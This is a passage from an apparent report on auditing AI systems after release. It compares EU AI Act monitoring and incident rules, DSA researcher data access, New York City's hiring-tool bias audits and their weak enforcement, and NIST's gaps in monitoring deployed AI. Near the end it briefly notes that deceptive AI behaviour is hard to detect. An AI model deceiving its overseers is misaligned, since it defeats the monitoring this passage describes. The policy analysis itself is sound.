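Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which came into force on 27 July 2026, delayed the AI Act's high-risk obligations, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Obligations for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, therefore describes the Act as applying only in part until 2028. Systems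 already on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design later changes significantly.

Three articles are most relevant to audits of high-risk systems after release:

- Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, to check that it still complies with the Act. The data may come from deployers or other sources.
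- Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of overseeing it, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use.
- Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the national authority, normally within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights.

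Article 72 comes close to requiring a post-hoc audit, but it sets no sample size and no minimum accuracy for the reviewer. A provider could read a few hundred records and still miss a serious fault. Six months of logs may also be too little for some systems. In the running example, six months would yield about 60 cases of deleted data, which is enough to study. But the logs of a tool that predicts reoffending could be gone years before anyone knew whether its predictions were right.

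User reports can be one of the "other sources" under Article 72, and Article 85 lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act complain to the national authority. But nothing requires a provider to have users lead an audit.

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have been subject to separate rules since August 2025. The Act classes the most capable of these models as having "systemic risk". Under Article 55, their providers must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and report serious incidents. Providers must therefore run a simulated audit, but they don't have to review ordinary chats. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026, and the amending regulation expands the enforcement role of its AI Office, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

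None of the three faults in the running example would clearly count as a serious incident. Even the deleted spreadsheets would qualify only if the loss amounted to serious harm to property. A general chatbot that answers questions about benefits also differs from the high-risk systems that public authorities use to decide who receives them.

Orrick also notes that the amendments extend the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias. Auditors need such data because they cannot compare how a system treats different ethnic groups without knowing which group each person belongs to.

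### Researchers' access under the Digital Services Act

The AI Act gives independent researchers no general right to a developer's logs. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) does give them access to data from very large online platforms and search engines, which the European Commission designates because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The DSA therefore covers the recommendation algorithm of a large social network, but it covers a chatbot only if the chatbot is part of a designated service or the Commission designates it.

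Under Article 40, researchers who want non-public data apply to a national regulator. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. If the regulator approves the application, it sends the platform a request. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes if it lacks the data or if sharing the data would seriously endanger security or confidential information, such as trade secrets. Detailed rules for this procedure came into force on 29 October 2025.

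The research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU or what the platform does about them. These risks include harm to elections, fundamental rights and public health. A study of whether a recommender promotes eating disorders would easily qualify, but a study of whether it sometimes recommends the same video twice would not.

Article 40 also requires platforms to give qualifying researchers access to public data on their services without full vetting. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing this access. Article 40 does not mention test accounts, and access to public posts can't replace a sock-puppet audit because it doesn't show which posts the algorithm chose for a given person.

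The DSA separately requires designated services to pay each year for an independent audit of their compliance. The audit covers duties such as handling complaints, as well as what an algorithm does.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is much more specific about method. It prohibits employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has completed a bias audit within the past year. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the official guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the audit must be post-hoc, using historical data from the tool's real use. Auditors may run a simulated audit with test data only if there is too little historical data for a statistically significant result.

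The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. For a tool that selects applicants, the ratio compares selection rates in the same way as the four-fifths rule. If the tool selects 20% of men and 10% of women, the ratio for women is 0.5. The employer has to publish the results. Local Law 144 does not require the employer to act on them, but other laws against discrimination still apply.

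Employers may also pool their records, which can hide a disparity at one of them. Suppose ten employers each use the same tool on 500 men and 500 women. Nine select 20% of both groups, but the tenth selects 20% of men and 10% of women. The pooled rates are 20% for men and 19% for women, so all ten employers could publish a ratio of 0.95, even though the tenth employer's own ratio is 0.5.

Auditors may not infer applicants' race or sex from names or other information. This prevents mistaken guesses, but an employer that never asked applicants for these details may have to rely on other employers' records or test data. The guidance also bars auditors who work for the employer or vendor, helped develop the tool, or have a material financial interest in either company. The city does not approve auditors, so employers can choose their own.

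The table compares what the laws do with each method after an AI system is in use.

| Law | End-user audit | Post-hoc audit | Simulated audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Permits: people can complain and providers can use their reports | Largely requires: providers must analyse performance data, but choose the method | Permits |
| AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Permits | Permits, and requires providers to track serious incidents | Requires, including adversarial testing |
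| DSA, Article 40 | Ignores | Permits: researchers can request platform data | Ignores |
| Local Law 144 | Accepts complaints, but does not use applicants' judgements in the audit | Requires if there is enough historical data | Permits as a fallback |

### Complaints and active checking in New York

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review that called the city's first two years of enforcement, from July 2023 to June 2025, "ineffective". The city had relied mainly on complaints, and the Comptroller tested both this approach and the city's own checks.

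The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint line by calling the city's 311 number with questions or complaints about hiring tools, in effect a small simulated audit of the city. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the calls never reached the responsible department. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an article on an IT company's website, reports 12 test calls and only two real complaints in two years. With 12 calls, the true share of misdirected calls could be roughly 43% to 95%, which is bad even at the low end.

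Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Better call handling would not solve the whole problem, because the city tells people in its guidance to include the tool's name and type in a complaint. Applicants don't have that information when an employer breaks the law by not telling them about its tool.

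Active checking produced far more leads, but only when the reviewers were thorough. The city examined 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, including problems with auditors' independence, the data used and how companies posted the results. If all 17 are real and include the one the city found, the city caught at most about 6% of them. DLA Piper reports that the city had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted its technology office.

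These figures do not show that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law, since the violations are unconfirmed and one company may account for several. The review also missed the most complete form of non-compliance, publishing no audit, because its 32 companies came from lists compiled from published audits. Checking an audit's paperwork does not show whether the hiring tool discriminates.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. The first point is weak, because a complaint system that loses most test calls would produce few complaints even if violations were common. Timko and Schmidt, whose company sells bias audits, report that the department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. The department declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

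Enforcement may have become more active since then. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and names algorithmic decision-making as one of the department's priorities. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, so an employer that expected to be checked would have reason to comply.

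### The gaps NIST names

Laws that require monitoring without specifying a method depend on shared standards, and NIST's report on deployed AI lists the lack of such standards among its main findings. Rao and colleagues held three workshops in 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. They distinguish gaps, which are neglected subjects, from barriers, which are known obstacles such as cost.

| Area | Gaps |
|---|---|
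| All monitoring | A lack of trusted guidelines and standards; little direct visibility into models; immature systems for sharing information |
| Whether the system works as intended | A lack of systematic tools for comparing models; a need for performance baselines and thresholds |
| Infrastructure | Poor tracking of costs other than computing |
| People's interaction with the system | Too little research on how people and AI influence each other; limited knowledge of users' intentions, their behaviour and who they are; underuse of data on usage |
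| Compliance | Minimal tracking of violations of terms of service |
| Effects on society | A lack of measures of benefit; incident records that miss large-scale effects |

The report names the difficulty of detecting deceptive behaviour as a barrier, although this list of gaps has no separate entry for security. Other barriers include changes in performance over time, a shortage of reliable answers to check against, and logs scattered across computer systems.

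Of the 11 gaps that are each specific to a single area, five concern how people interact with AI. Rao and colleagues also found that this subject came up more often, relative to others, among workshop participants than in the papers, and they suggest that researchers may be neglecting it. The comparison depends on who attended and which papers the team chose, but it fits the weaknesses of log reviews and simulated users.

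The literature review covers papers released up to June 2025, so it predates much of the evidence on these methods. Researchers can now compare models systematically by replaying the same conversations through each one, and the MonitrLLM pilot recorded users' intentions directly. Incident records are harder to fix, because a harm spread thinly across thousands of people may not be visible in any one person's case. A form that collects one incident at a time can therefore miss it, however many people fill it in.
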